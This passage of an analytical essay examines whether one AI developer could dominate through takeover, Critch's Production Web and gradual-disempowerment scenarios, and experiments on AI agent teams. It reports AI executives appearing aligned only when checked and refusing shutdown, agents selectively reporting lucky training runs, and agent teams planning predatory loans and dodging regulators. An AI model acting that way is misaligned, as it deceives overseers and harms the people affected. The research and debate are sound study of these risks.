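If the lag is 15 days, the attack time 30 days and the defence time 3 days, a follower whose takeoff is as long as the leader's can defend itself, because the lag and defence time total 18 days, which is less than the attack time. If the follower's developer spends an extra 20 days on safety tests during takeoff, the total rises to 38 days and the leader wins. If the follower's takeoff is instead more than 15 days shorter than the leader's, the follower finishes first and takes the lead.

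Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the shape of a takeoff matters too. He imagined a system that takes nine months to get from human level to the point where its own work drives most of its improvement, and another three months to become strongly superintelligent. A developer with a six-month lead would have a strong superintelligence three months before its nearest rival's system was driving most of its own improvement.

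Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the lag is still six months, and that in their simple model a completed defence stops any attack, however capable the attacker. They admit that Bostrom's argument is stronger if defences can fail. A defence that keeps out an equally capable system might not keep out a far more capable one. In that case, a six-month lead becomes more dangerous as progress speeds up.

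### Whether gains stay in one project

The disagreement about how far ahead a leader could get goes back to a 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Hanson expected an AI revolution to be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones. Mechanical gears helped people build steam engines, and steam engines helped them build railways. Many inventors contributed, and each could use what the others had done. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve itself to keep most of the gains, since each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

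Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools, selling none of them, until it can take over much of the world economy. He doubted that investors should believe such a pitch. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had tried something similar in the 1960s, and the whole industry adopted his ideas, but his laboratory never became dominant. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could improve its own intelligence, while Engelbart's tools had left his researchers' brains unchanged.

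One participant in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of whose predictions were better, argues that computing power has turned out to matter more than Yudkowsky expected. This makes it harder for a small project to surprise everyone with a clever idea, because it would also need many chips. But it could help a large developer stay ahead, since rivals cannot copy a data centre as they might copy an idea.

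Christiano argued that change would be gradual because, before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is fairly good at it, and many people will already be using it. The first very capable system would then have to get ahead of the many slightly less capable ones already in use. Under a test he proposed in 2018, takeoff counts as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would still be extremely fast by historical standards.

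A gradual takeoff does not by itself rule out dominance. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, it makes no difference as long as it is equally gradual for everyone. But if progress comes in small steps, a leader is less likely to open a long lag in a single jump, and others have more time to notice. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes an argument that China would probably see an American takeoff coming early enough to respond. But it adds that many influential people in China do not expect language models to lead to superintelligence, so they might watch the right projects and still misjudge them.

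The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, partly tested the two views. OpenAI announced its first in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. But by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek also had a reasoning model, R1, and released its weights that month. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated that R1 was 130 days behind the first publicly available closed model with an equal score.

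That is how Hanson would expect a new technique to spread. It is weaker evidence about a system close to dominance, because OpenAI's model could not stop DeepSeek from catching up.

### How far apart developers are now

A leader has to beat its nearest rival, so the shortest lag is usually the most important. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index in October 2026, with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5.1 came out at the beginning of September and Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October, so Google was about six weeks behind by this measure.

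The order also changes quickly. In November, Epoch AI had two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top.

Open-weight models are further behind. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as a given open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it a month earlier, so the result depends partly on the date of measurement.

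Estimates differ on whether the AI gap between the United States and China is narrowing or likely to widen. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews, reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put Chinese models' shortfall in performance at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, described how the gap might grow to as much as nine months because of factors including export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). The Bloomberg figures cannot be used in the inequality because they are percentages of a test score, and *L* is a length of time.

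Falling prices help developers that trail the leader. Epoch AI estimates that AI of a given quality gets about 13 times cheaper each year. At that rate, it costs a little over a quarter as much after six months, so a developer that arrives late can offer it to many more customers. But the leader benefits too, because it can run more copies of its best system for the same money.

All these comparisons use released models, but an attack could come from an unreleased one. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them.

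The cryptographic discoveries are rare evidence about those hidden models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that could help researchers find serious weaknesses in cryptography, and both made their discoveries "in recent months". Such close timing would have been very unlikely if one company had been years ahead of the other in this field. But the companies are withholding the exact dates, so the gap could just as well be three months as three days. They also do not say whether they found the same weaknesses.

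OpenAI may also have had a hint about where to look. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how researchers used a Claude model to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Any competitor could read it and try its own models on similar problems. If OpenAI did, the case is an example of gains spreading from one developer to another, but it is weaker evidence of how close the two would have been without contact.

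In the model, a lag of six weeks or three months can be long enough for the leader to take over the world. A six-week lag is decisive if an attack takes a month, but slower plans are likely to fail against nearby rivals. If the nearest rival is six weeks behind and needs two weeks to defend itself, the leader must complete its attack in less than eight weeks.

### AI that does AI research

A leader could extend its lead if its AI became good enough to take over AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a rough estimate of how quickly research effort could then grow. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AI systems that developers can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the supply of chips to run them grows 2.5-fold and the computing power each system needs falls to about a tenth. If these trends continue, AI's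 contribution to research would grow about 25-fold in the year after it matched that of people.

This would not automatically help the leader pull away. Suppose two developers' research efforts both grow 25-fold a year, and one is six weeks behind the other. The leader then has nearly one and a half times the follower's research effort (with a six-month lead, it would have five times), but the ratio and the lag both stay the same. The lag grows only if the leader's effort grows faster than the follower's, perhaps because the leader has more chips, or because its AI reaches some threshold first and it keeps the resulting discoveries secret.

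As of October 2026, AI could not do all of AI R&D. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented that lets a model learn from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen this method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

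Sol did best, but it appeared to have adapted methods it already knew. On a generous assessment, it achieved 35% of the human method's gain, which fell to 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs and reported the lucky results, which Fable 5 described in its notes as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

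Newer models had probably read about the human method during training but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same and gave up after several failed experiments. The models evidently lacked something besides the original idea. But this is one test based on one invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better on it than models would have done a year earlier.

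Evidence from inside the companies is more mixed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes OpenAI data from the first eight months of 2026, when researchers gave agents longer and harder tasks but seldom high-level planning. More than half of the successfully completed tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in Claude's work between major advances, but that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help.

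Agents that do most of the routine work can already speed up a laboratory, and rival laboratories have similar agents. But people still choose many of the problems and check the results. For AI research to produce a dominant system, one developer's agents would probably have to take over those tasks well before anyone else's.

### What would change the probability

| What to watch | Dominance is more likely if | Dominance is less likely if |
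|---|---|---|
| Lag between the leading developers' best models, including unreleased ones | It grows with each new generation | Rivals keep matching each advance within weeks |
| AI research by AI | One developer's agents invent important methods unaided, months before others' agents can | Several developers reach that point together |
| Chips | One developer obtains most of the new supply | Several developers have similar amounts |
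| Security flaws | AI can exploit serious flaws faster than defenders can repair them | Repairs take days and start before an attack |
| Recovery from attacks | Rivals depend on the same software and have no secure backups | Rivals use different software and can restore their models |

If a developer suddenly doubled its lead, Yudkowsky could see the start of a runaway process, and Hanson could see a new technique that others had not yet copied. The following months would provide better evidence. If the lead shrank again, as happened with reasoning models, that would support Hanson, but continued growth despite rivals' efforts to copy the technique would be a strong warning of a runaway process.

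The lag between unreleased models is the most useful of these measures, and outsiders know the least about it. Developers could tell a government or a shared auditor when each of their internal models first passed a particular test, without publishing the model or the test. The US government may already know roughly how long the lag was for the cryptographic weaknesses, since both companies say they reported their discoveries promptly.

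## Whether many systems are safe if each is aligned with its own user

If no AI system gets far enough ahead to dominate, many systems will work for many principals at once. Critch thinks humanity could still die out, even if alignment research succeeds and everyone has a capable system that tries to do what they want.

About half of Critch's motivation for his 2020 survey of research areas was concern that progress on single/single alignment would not be enough for human survival. He compared alignment researchers to the AI researchers who had made systems more capable and left safety for later. He also warned that solving alignment could create new dangers. For instance, a company that trusts its AI system will let it make more decisions, and its competitors may then feel they have to do the same.

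### Two loyal systems and two losing principals

Suppose two companies are about to release rival products, and each has an AI system that decides whether to test its product carefully or rush it out. If both test carefully, each company earns $3 million. If both rush, customers find faults in both products, and each company earns $1 million. If only one rushes, that company takes the whole market and earns $4 million, while the other earns nothing.

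| Earnings of A and B, in millions | B is cautious | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3 and 3 | 0 and 4 |
| A rushes | 4 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Company A's system tries to earn as much as possible for company A. If B is cautious, A earns 4 by rushing and 3 by being cautious. If B rushes, A earns 1 by rushing and 0 by being cautious. A's system therefore rushes whatever it expects B to do, and B's system does the same for the same reason. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company earns 1, when each would have earned 3 if both had been cautious.

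Both systems obeyed their owners without making a mistake, and more loyalty would not help. The owners would have done better if both systems had disobeyed them and insisted on testing.

A regulator could solve the problem with a fine of more than $1 million for rushing, because each company would then do better by being cautious, whatever the other did. Caution can also be the better choice if the companies may face the same decision again. Suppose they do so with probability *d* after each round, and each always rushes once the other has rushed. Lasting caution is then worth 3/(1 − *d*) and rushing first is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so caution is at least as good if *d* is one third or more. Finally, if the owners valued the other company's money more than a third as much as their own, they would want caution, and a loyal system would be cautious. These solutions change the rules, the chance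 of facing the choice again or what the owners want, but they don't change the systems' loyalty.

### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

Critch generalised this problem in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue regardless of which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route, and that person changes along the way. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else.

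Critch believes some dangerous processes involving AI are similar. Aligning or shutting down one system would not stop them, and might be harder than changing the conditions under which all the systems operate. He suggests looking for the feedback that keeps such a process going. In a market, fast producers take business from slow ones, so production speeds up no matter which company is ahead. Another example is AI companies lowering their safety standards to keep up with one another. Some feedback processes are useful, and Critch supports a proposal to have regulators compete to find the best ways of controlling AI risks.

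He also applies the idea to war, imagining two countries that build AI systems to detect attacks and threaten to annihilate any attacker. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in another the faulty system gives a false alarm to human officers who have orders to retaliate. More reliable detectors would make both versions less likely, but putting people in charge of the response does not help if their orders are the same.

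### The Production Web

Critch's main story is about an economy that gradually stops needing people:

1. Researchers publish a new method for building AI that can use language and make plans. Competing technology companies turn it into software that advises managers.
2. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work, including settling conflicts among staff. Companies that do not automate fall behind.
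3. Highly automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities trade more and more with one another, because they can make deals quickly. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One of these companies develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of the companies. The workers receive generous payments.
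5. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators can no longer follow the money. Goods are so cheap that it is hard to argue in court that the companies are harming consumers.
6. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are too well defended, and too important to daily life, for people to shut them down.
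7. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Eventually nobody can survive.

In Critch's second version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, some banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, so stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose importance. In the fastest version, software organisations that trade in a new currency begin covering the Earth with factories after about a year.

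People die out in every version of the story, and Critch sees all the versions as illustrating one process, competitive pressure to produce. But he chose the endings himself, so their similarity is not evidence that a real economy would end the same way.

He recommends two kinds of remedy and thinks both are probably necessary. Developers could give every AI system a strong preference against human extinction, and societies could reduce the pressure to compete and create more cooperative ways of doing business.

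### What an aligned chief executive would do

In a discussion of the essay, Christiano asked Critch to identify the decision that does the harm. An AI chief executive aligned with its company's shareholders would automate the company, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But in the story, the company eventually stops benefiting its shareholders. Christiano asked why the executive would let this happen when it could keep gathering resources and still let the shareholders decide how to use them.

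He expected an aligned executive to explain the danger to its board and ask for help preventing it. If food and oxygen became scarce, the executive would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for its factories. He argued that competition might force companies to invest almost everything they earned, but it would not determine who finally benefited.

Christiano saw two ways to complete the story. Aligned executives might hand control to unaligned ones, which would be an ordinary failure of alignment. Or the aligned executives might want to benefit people but lose to their competitors if they did, and then Critch would have to explain why benefiting people put them at such a disadvantage.

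The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy also thought the story was about misaligned systems, since the management software does not do what its users want. She accepted that aligned systems could harm one another's users, as in the two-company example, and that research might prevent this. But she argued that people could leave much of that research to the aligned systems, and that these systems would also have a reason to make themselves more cooperative, even if they saw only a small chance that others would do the same.

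A small chance can be enough in the two-company example. Suppose a system commits to being cautious if, and only if, it can confirm that the other has made the same commitment. This commitment can help the system but can't hurt it. If the other has made the commitment, both earn 3. If it hasn't, the first system rushes and earns at least 1, as it would have anyway.

This argument depends on reliable checks. Suppose genuine commitments always pass, but a system planning to rush can pass with a fake commitment 10% of the time. A committed system will then sometimes be cautious against a rival that rushes, and get nothing. Committing is worthwhile only if there is more than about a 5.6% chance that the other system has genuinely committed. If fakes succeed half the time, that chance has to be above 50%.

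### Boards that order speed

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and described how a company might lose some of it. The board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its decisions. The directors find that these meetings make the company slow and uncompetitive, so they tell the executive to act more often without consulting them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead.

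Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may hinder one. On this account, the harmful decision is the board's order to go faster, much like the decision to rush in the two-company example.

Christiano considered this a central case of misalignment. The executive keeps the board satisfied from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants, and it behaves well only when someone can check. Another participant suggested that the degree of misalignment depends largely on how difficult the checks are. If a small team could do a check in a couple of days, the system would be only slightly misaligned, and competition would be the main reason for skipping the check. If a check took a large fraction of the effort of training the system, the system was poorly aligned from the start.

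An executive that warns its board and then obeys is aligned in the narrow sense, because it is trying to do what the board wants. But by the end of the Production Web nobody can stop the companies, and an executive that refuses to stop when its board asks is not aligned even in that sense. Christiano is therefore right that the story, as Critch first told it, includes a failure of single/single alignment. The two-company example includes no such failure, yet both principals still lose. Christiano agreed that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining.

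Critch also warned against treating almost perfectly aligned systems as if they were perfect. One to the millionth power is still one, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If 0.9999 is the chance that a decision goes well, this is the chance that a million decisions all go well.

The figure would be the chance of human survival only if the errors were independent and any one of them was fatal. A million such decisions would produce about a hundred errors on average, and a society that could cope with 150 would almost certainly survive. The errors may not be independent either. If they all came from one flaw in weights that every system shared, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that they all happened together, and otherwise none would happen. Survival would then be far more likely, but if the errors did happen, no system would be left unaffected to help repair the damage.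 Critch is right that small errors can add up, but the figure is not an estimate of how likely extinction is.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that bargaining would fail if everyone's life depended on it. He argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown. They already regulate companies, and invade small countries, for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers did not lie to them, they would know about the danger. Shulman thought that reasonably effective single/single alignment would remove most of the risk, though he accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers.

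Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most.

He had become far more pessimistic by October 2024. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave a 35% chance that humans would go extinct because they lost control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, and another 50% that they would go extinct after gradually handing control of the Earth to AI. One reader objected that before AI was advanced enough to run an economy without people, it would probably have made some quicker catastrophe possible.

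Critch's reason for expecting the slower route had also changed somewhat. He wrote in the same post that he expected a significant and increasingly powerful part of humanity to be content with it. If he is right, failed bargaining is only part of the problem, because some principals would be getting what they wanted.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument without relying on companies that try to maximise production. Krueger, who wrote with Critch in 2020, is a co-author. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. But these institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. The paper calls the effect of this need "implicit" alignment, using "alignment"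 in a wider sense. Kulveit and colleagues fear that it will disappear once AI can do all of these things better.

In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what companies produce. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to please its citizens, as is already true of some governments funded by oil. It could also replace police and soldiers, who might refuse an order, with machines that would obey.

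Culture might change too. An ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out, because the communities that adopt it lose to others. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without being harmed by it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that trying to fix one of these problems may make another worse. For example, if a government pays an income to everyone who has lost their wages, those people will rely on the government at a time when it no longer needs them.

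The authors think society could drift away from human interests even if no AI system sought power and each one followed its instructions. They therefore believe that "merely(!)" aligning one powerful system would be easier than what people actually have to do.

People could lose power in relative or absolute terms. In the relative case, they might be richer than they are today but control an ever smaller share of the economy. In the absolute case, AI systems might outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford to live.

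*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that this and similar scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is questionable, because a country whose institutions were failing might also struggle to build data centres and keep them supplied with chips and electricity.

### Who would lose power

*Gradual Disempowerment* revived the earlier dispute. In an online discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt cited Christiano and Kosoy and said he still doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could align each system with their intentions at little extra cost. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power.

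Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, asked where the money would go, since the profits of AI-run companies should make their human owners rich. He wanted a plausible story in which AI ended up with power and no shareholder, dictator or corrupt politician kept it. He also asked what would stop a politician from winning votes by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods. Rob Wiblin raised a similar point about ownership when he interviewed David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper. Duvenaud thought ordinary competition could cause a race to the bottom even if everyone's AI was perfectly aligned.

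Tom Davidson developed the objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson agreed that most people could lose their influence, but saw little reason to think that the leaders of governments and AI companies would lose theirs. He guessed that everyone losing power even though alignment was solved was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

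Kulveit answered that people can keep a formal position but lose the power that once came with it. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects British taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. If a government's AI systems are aligned with the state as an institution, its ministers could lose power in much the same way.

Another participant replied that English kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I lost a war with Parliament and was executed, and Parliament's supporters later drove out James II. The kings who gave up their remaining powers peacefully knew what had happened to those who resisted. If AI took power from governments in this way, it would look much more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

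Davidson's objection is consistent with much of Critch's original claim. If a few owners and officials keep their power and everyone else loses it, then single/single alignment has not protected most people. The critics mainly disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether the few would also lose power, which depends partly on whether they could agree to stop.

### Whether agreements would come in time

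Davidson thought such an agreement would be fairly easy to reach. Only a few governments and companies would have to take part, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger and help them negotiate. The parties would also deal with one another repeatedly, and in the two-company example, a one-in-three chance of another round was enough to make caution worthwhile.

Davidson then made the best case he could for the other side. There might be about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones adapting their models. Customers might prefer AI that flattered them, so companies might stop offering AI that told them unwelcome truths. Countries might also be unable to check each other's promises. To confirm that a foreign AI system would keep an agreement, one country's AI would have to inspect that system's code and training data, but the other country would not allow this until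 it was sure the inspecting AI would not pass on its secrets. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought the scenario unlikely.

Another obstacle to cooperation is that there is usually no obviously right way to divide the gains. Two companies could agree that both should slow down and still argue for years about which should slow down more.

Steven Byrnes, who also researches AI safety, was unsure whether good advisers would be enough. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI system that satisfies unwise people's preferences will not make them wise. Someone may want to survive and also want never to question a cherished belief. If the belief is dangerous, a system that respects the second wish may let its user die while following the user's preferences. Developers could build AI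 that gave more weight to people's considered wishes, but it would then be changing its users as well as serving them.

In a 2021 interview with AI research podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano distinguished many later coordination failures from the risks people have to deal with now. If AI sped up history so much that centuries' worth of change happened in a few years and then a nuclear war broke out, people might think AI had started it. For the AI systems, it would be one of many problems that had arisen over what was, to them, a very long time. Christiano thought such problems belonged to a future civilisation run largely by AI. He was more concerned about dangers that might come before AI was good enough to help.

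Kosoy's proposal works best if aligned systems become good at designing and checking agreements before companies hand them much control. If the systems become good at running companies first, boards may stop holding regular meetings with them years before anyone can negotiate a general slowdown.

Christiano did expect something like gradual disempowerment if alignment failed. He told Filan that people would probably understand less and less of what was happening, like someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions never seem to lead to anything. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar future but think it could happen even if each system did what its developer wanted.

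### What it costs to serve people

The other main disagreement is about how much a company or country would lose by continuing to serve people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. In his example, people on average reinvest 99% of their income, but one person reinvests only 95% and spends the rest. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the share falls by only about a third. In either case, the person becomes thousands of times richer and can easily afford to support others.

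A company falls much further behind its rivals if serving people slows its growth more. Suppose that serving people reduces its growth rate by a fraction *c*. By the time its rivals have grown *G*-fold, its size relative to theirs will have fallen to *G*^(−*c*) of what it was. If its rivals grow 10,000-fold, a company that loses 4% of its growth rate keeps 69% of its relative size. A company that loses 25% keeps 10%, and one that loses 50% keeps 1%.

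Critch thought that even small advantages would matter over time. He imagined two countries that both want to preserve human values. A group in one country cares only about efficiency and makes that country more productive, so the other country copies the group's methods to keep up. Christiano asked why this group would be more productive than others who had equally well-aligned AI and also invested for the future.

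Critch answered that the parts of each society devoted to production would cooperate very well with one another and eventually overwhelm the societies they belonged to. Christiano did not see why they would cooperate, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese manufacturers for free would do worse than one that sold them. The two men did not settle the question.

Christiano's calculation also assumes that a slightly less competitive company loses ground slowly. This is reasonable for investors, but in some markets only the fastest company wins the business. If automated buyers accept the first good offer, a company that waits a day for its directors' approval may lose every contract. Giving away a tenth of its profits would do it less harm than the delay.

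One of the paper's authors told Davidson that his main worry was a severe trade-off between safety and performance. Someone might know how to align AI properly, but the method might reduce performance so much that competition would prevent people from using it. Greenblatt's objection does not rule this out, because he assumed that the trade-off would be small. But he was also somewhat sceptical of the paper's scenario if nobody had solved alignment.

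Companies could start measuring now whether they lose more customers when humans regularly check their AI agents, by giving the same agents the same work with and without those checks.

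## How groups of AI agents have behaved in experiments and real incidents

Researchers can experiment on a small team of agents, although they can't rerun a whole economy to see whether loyal AI systems would ruin it. They give the same job to a single agent and to a team of agents that all run on the same model, then check whether the team behaves as well as the single agent.

### The same model alone and in a team

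*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, compares groups of agents with single agents on 12 tasks, mainly using the model Claude Opus 4.1. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal for a client. Its agents had roles such as research director or web-search intern, and they emailed one another. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several coding agents wrote a program, either to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

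In every task, the agents could get better business results by behaving less ethically. False news stories attracted more views, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending the patient home. The consultancy tasks came from real cases in which US federal agencies took action against companies.

For the consultancy tasks, the single agent also received a list of the roles and had to imagine a discussion among them before writing. An AI judge scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, using criteria adapted from the constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. Shen and colleagues counted the false stories that the programs recommended and the sepsis cases that they missed.

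On average, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics. In a blog post with the same title, Shen and colleagues describe a bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because this would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It also planned how to minimise regulators' scrutiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

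Single agents scored higher on ethics than teams partly because they refused more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores. But when Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the gap fell only from 2.92 points to 2.27, on a scale from 1 to 7. The remaining gap is 1.59 standard deviations. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random single-agent proposal would score higher than a random team proposal about 87% of the time.

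Crowdworkers also rated 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. They gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the teams 0.38, a gap of 0.87 standard deviations. The AI judge's gap on the same proposals was twice as large, so either it exaggerated the difference or the human ratings were noisier. The human ratings still imply that a single agent's proposal would score higher than a team's about 73% of the time.

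The transcripts suggest two causes. The first is that managers divided the work and left ethics out of the instructions. An agent assigned only the financial projections made them without considering what the loans would do to borrowers, while an agent working alone was given the whole problem.

Agents also failed to correct one another. Some consultancy agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that would recommend as much misinformation as possible. The colleague had written a more balanced program itself, but approved the strategy anyway.

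Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default", where "alignment" means following the developer's published rules. It is less clear that the team was misaligned in the narrower sense of not trying to do what a principal wants, because the bank had asked for profit and the team pursued it more eagerly than the single agent did. The team was misaligned in this sense too if Anthropic, whose rules it broke, also counts as a principal.

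Team structure made little difference across 90 randomly generated consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, but the choice of model made a large difference. Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives differences in ethics scores on the 0-to-1 scale. Its last column adds up Shen and colleagues' estimates to compare a team of the newer model with a single agent of the older one.

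| Setting | Opus 4.1 team minus single Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 team minus single Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 team minus single Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| News recommendation | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.07 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

The gap almost disappeared in two settings and stayed the same in the third. Even in the third, the newer team did better than the older single agent, because Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in a team. Improving the individual model therefore helped the teams a great deal, but a developer could not have predicted whether it would close the gap.

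Two OpenAI models showed no clear gap, but this is weak evidence that they make safer teams. GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to write its emails in the right format.

### How the size of a group changes its choices

A developer that tests a team of ten agents may later run a thousand. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used a simple game to study how group size can change the outcome. Two agents meet at random, and each chooses one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Every agent remembers its last five meetings, and play continues until the whole group has settled on one word.

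Flint and colleagues tested four models on eleven pairs of words. Either word in a pair would do equally well, so any regular preference comes from the agents. Sometimes the group strengthened a preference that single agents already had. In other cases the group developed a strong preference although single agents had none, or it settled on the word that its members had at first disfavoured. With "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies, but for two of the models the groups settled on "her", and for the other two they settled on "his".

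Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the chance of settling on "African" rose with the number of agents:

| Agents | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance matches at the start can decide the outcome in a group of three agents, but their effect averages out in a group of a thousand. A slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories then pushes the larger group the same way every time.

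Flint and colleagues describe this with an equation. An agent's memory can be in any of 1,365 states. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents in state *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*, then in a very large group

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term counts agents leaving state *k*, and the sum counts agents arriving in it. The equation has no random element, so the starting point determines the result. For most pairs of words, the group moves towards agreement on one particular word. The group size at which this became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

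Flint and colleagues call these results "collective misalignment", meaning only that the group's choice differs from its members' preferences. They say this is not misalignment with human values. They also simulated the larger groups using each model's measured probabilities instead of running the model every time. The experiment still suggests that tests with few agents can mislead. A developer who ran ten agents a few times might see both outcomes and conclude that the group had no consistent choice, when a thousand of the same agents would choose the same word every time.

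### Messages that are harmless one at a time

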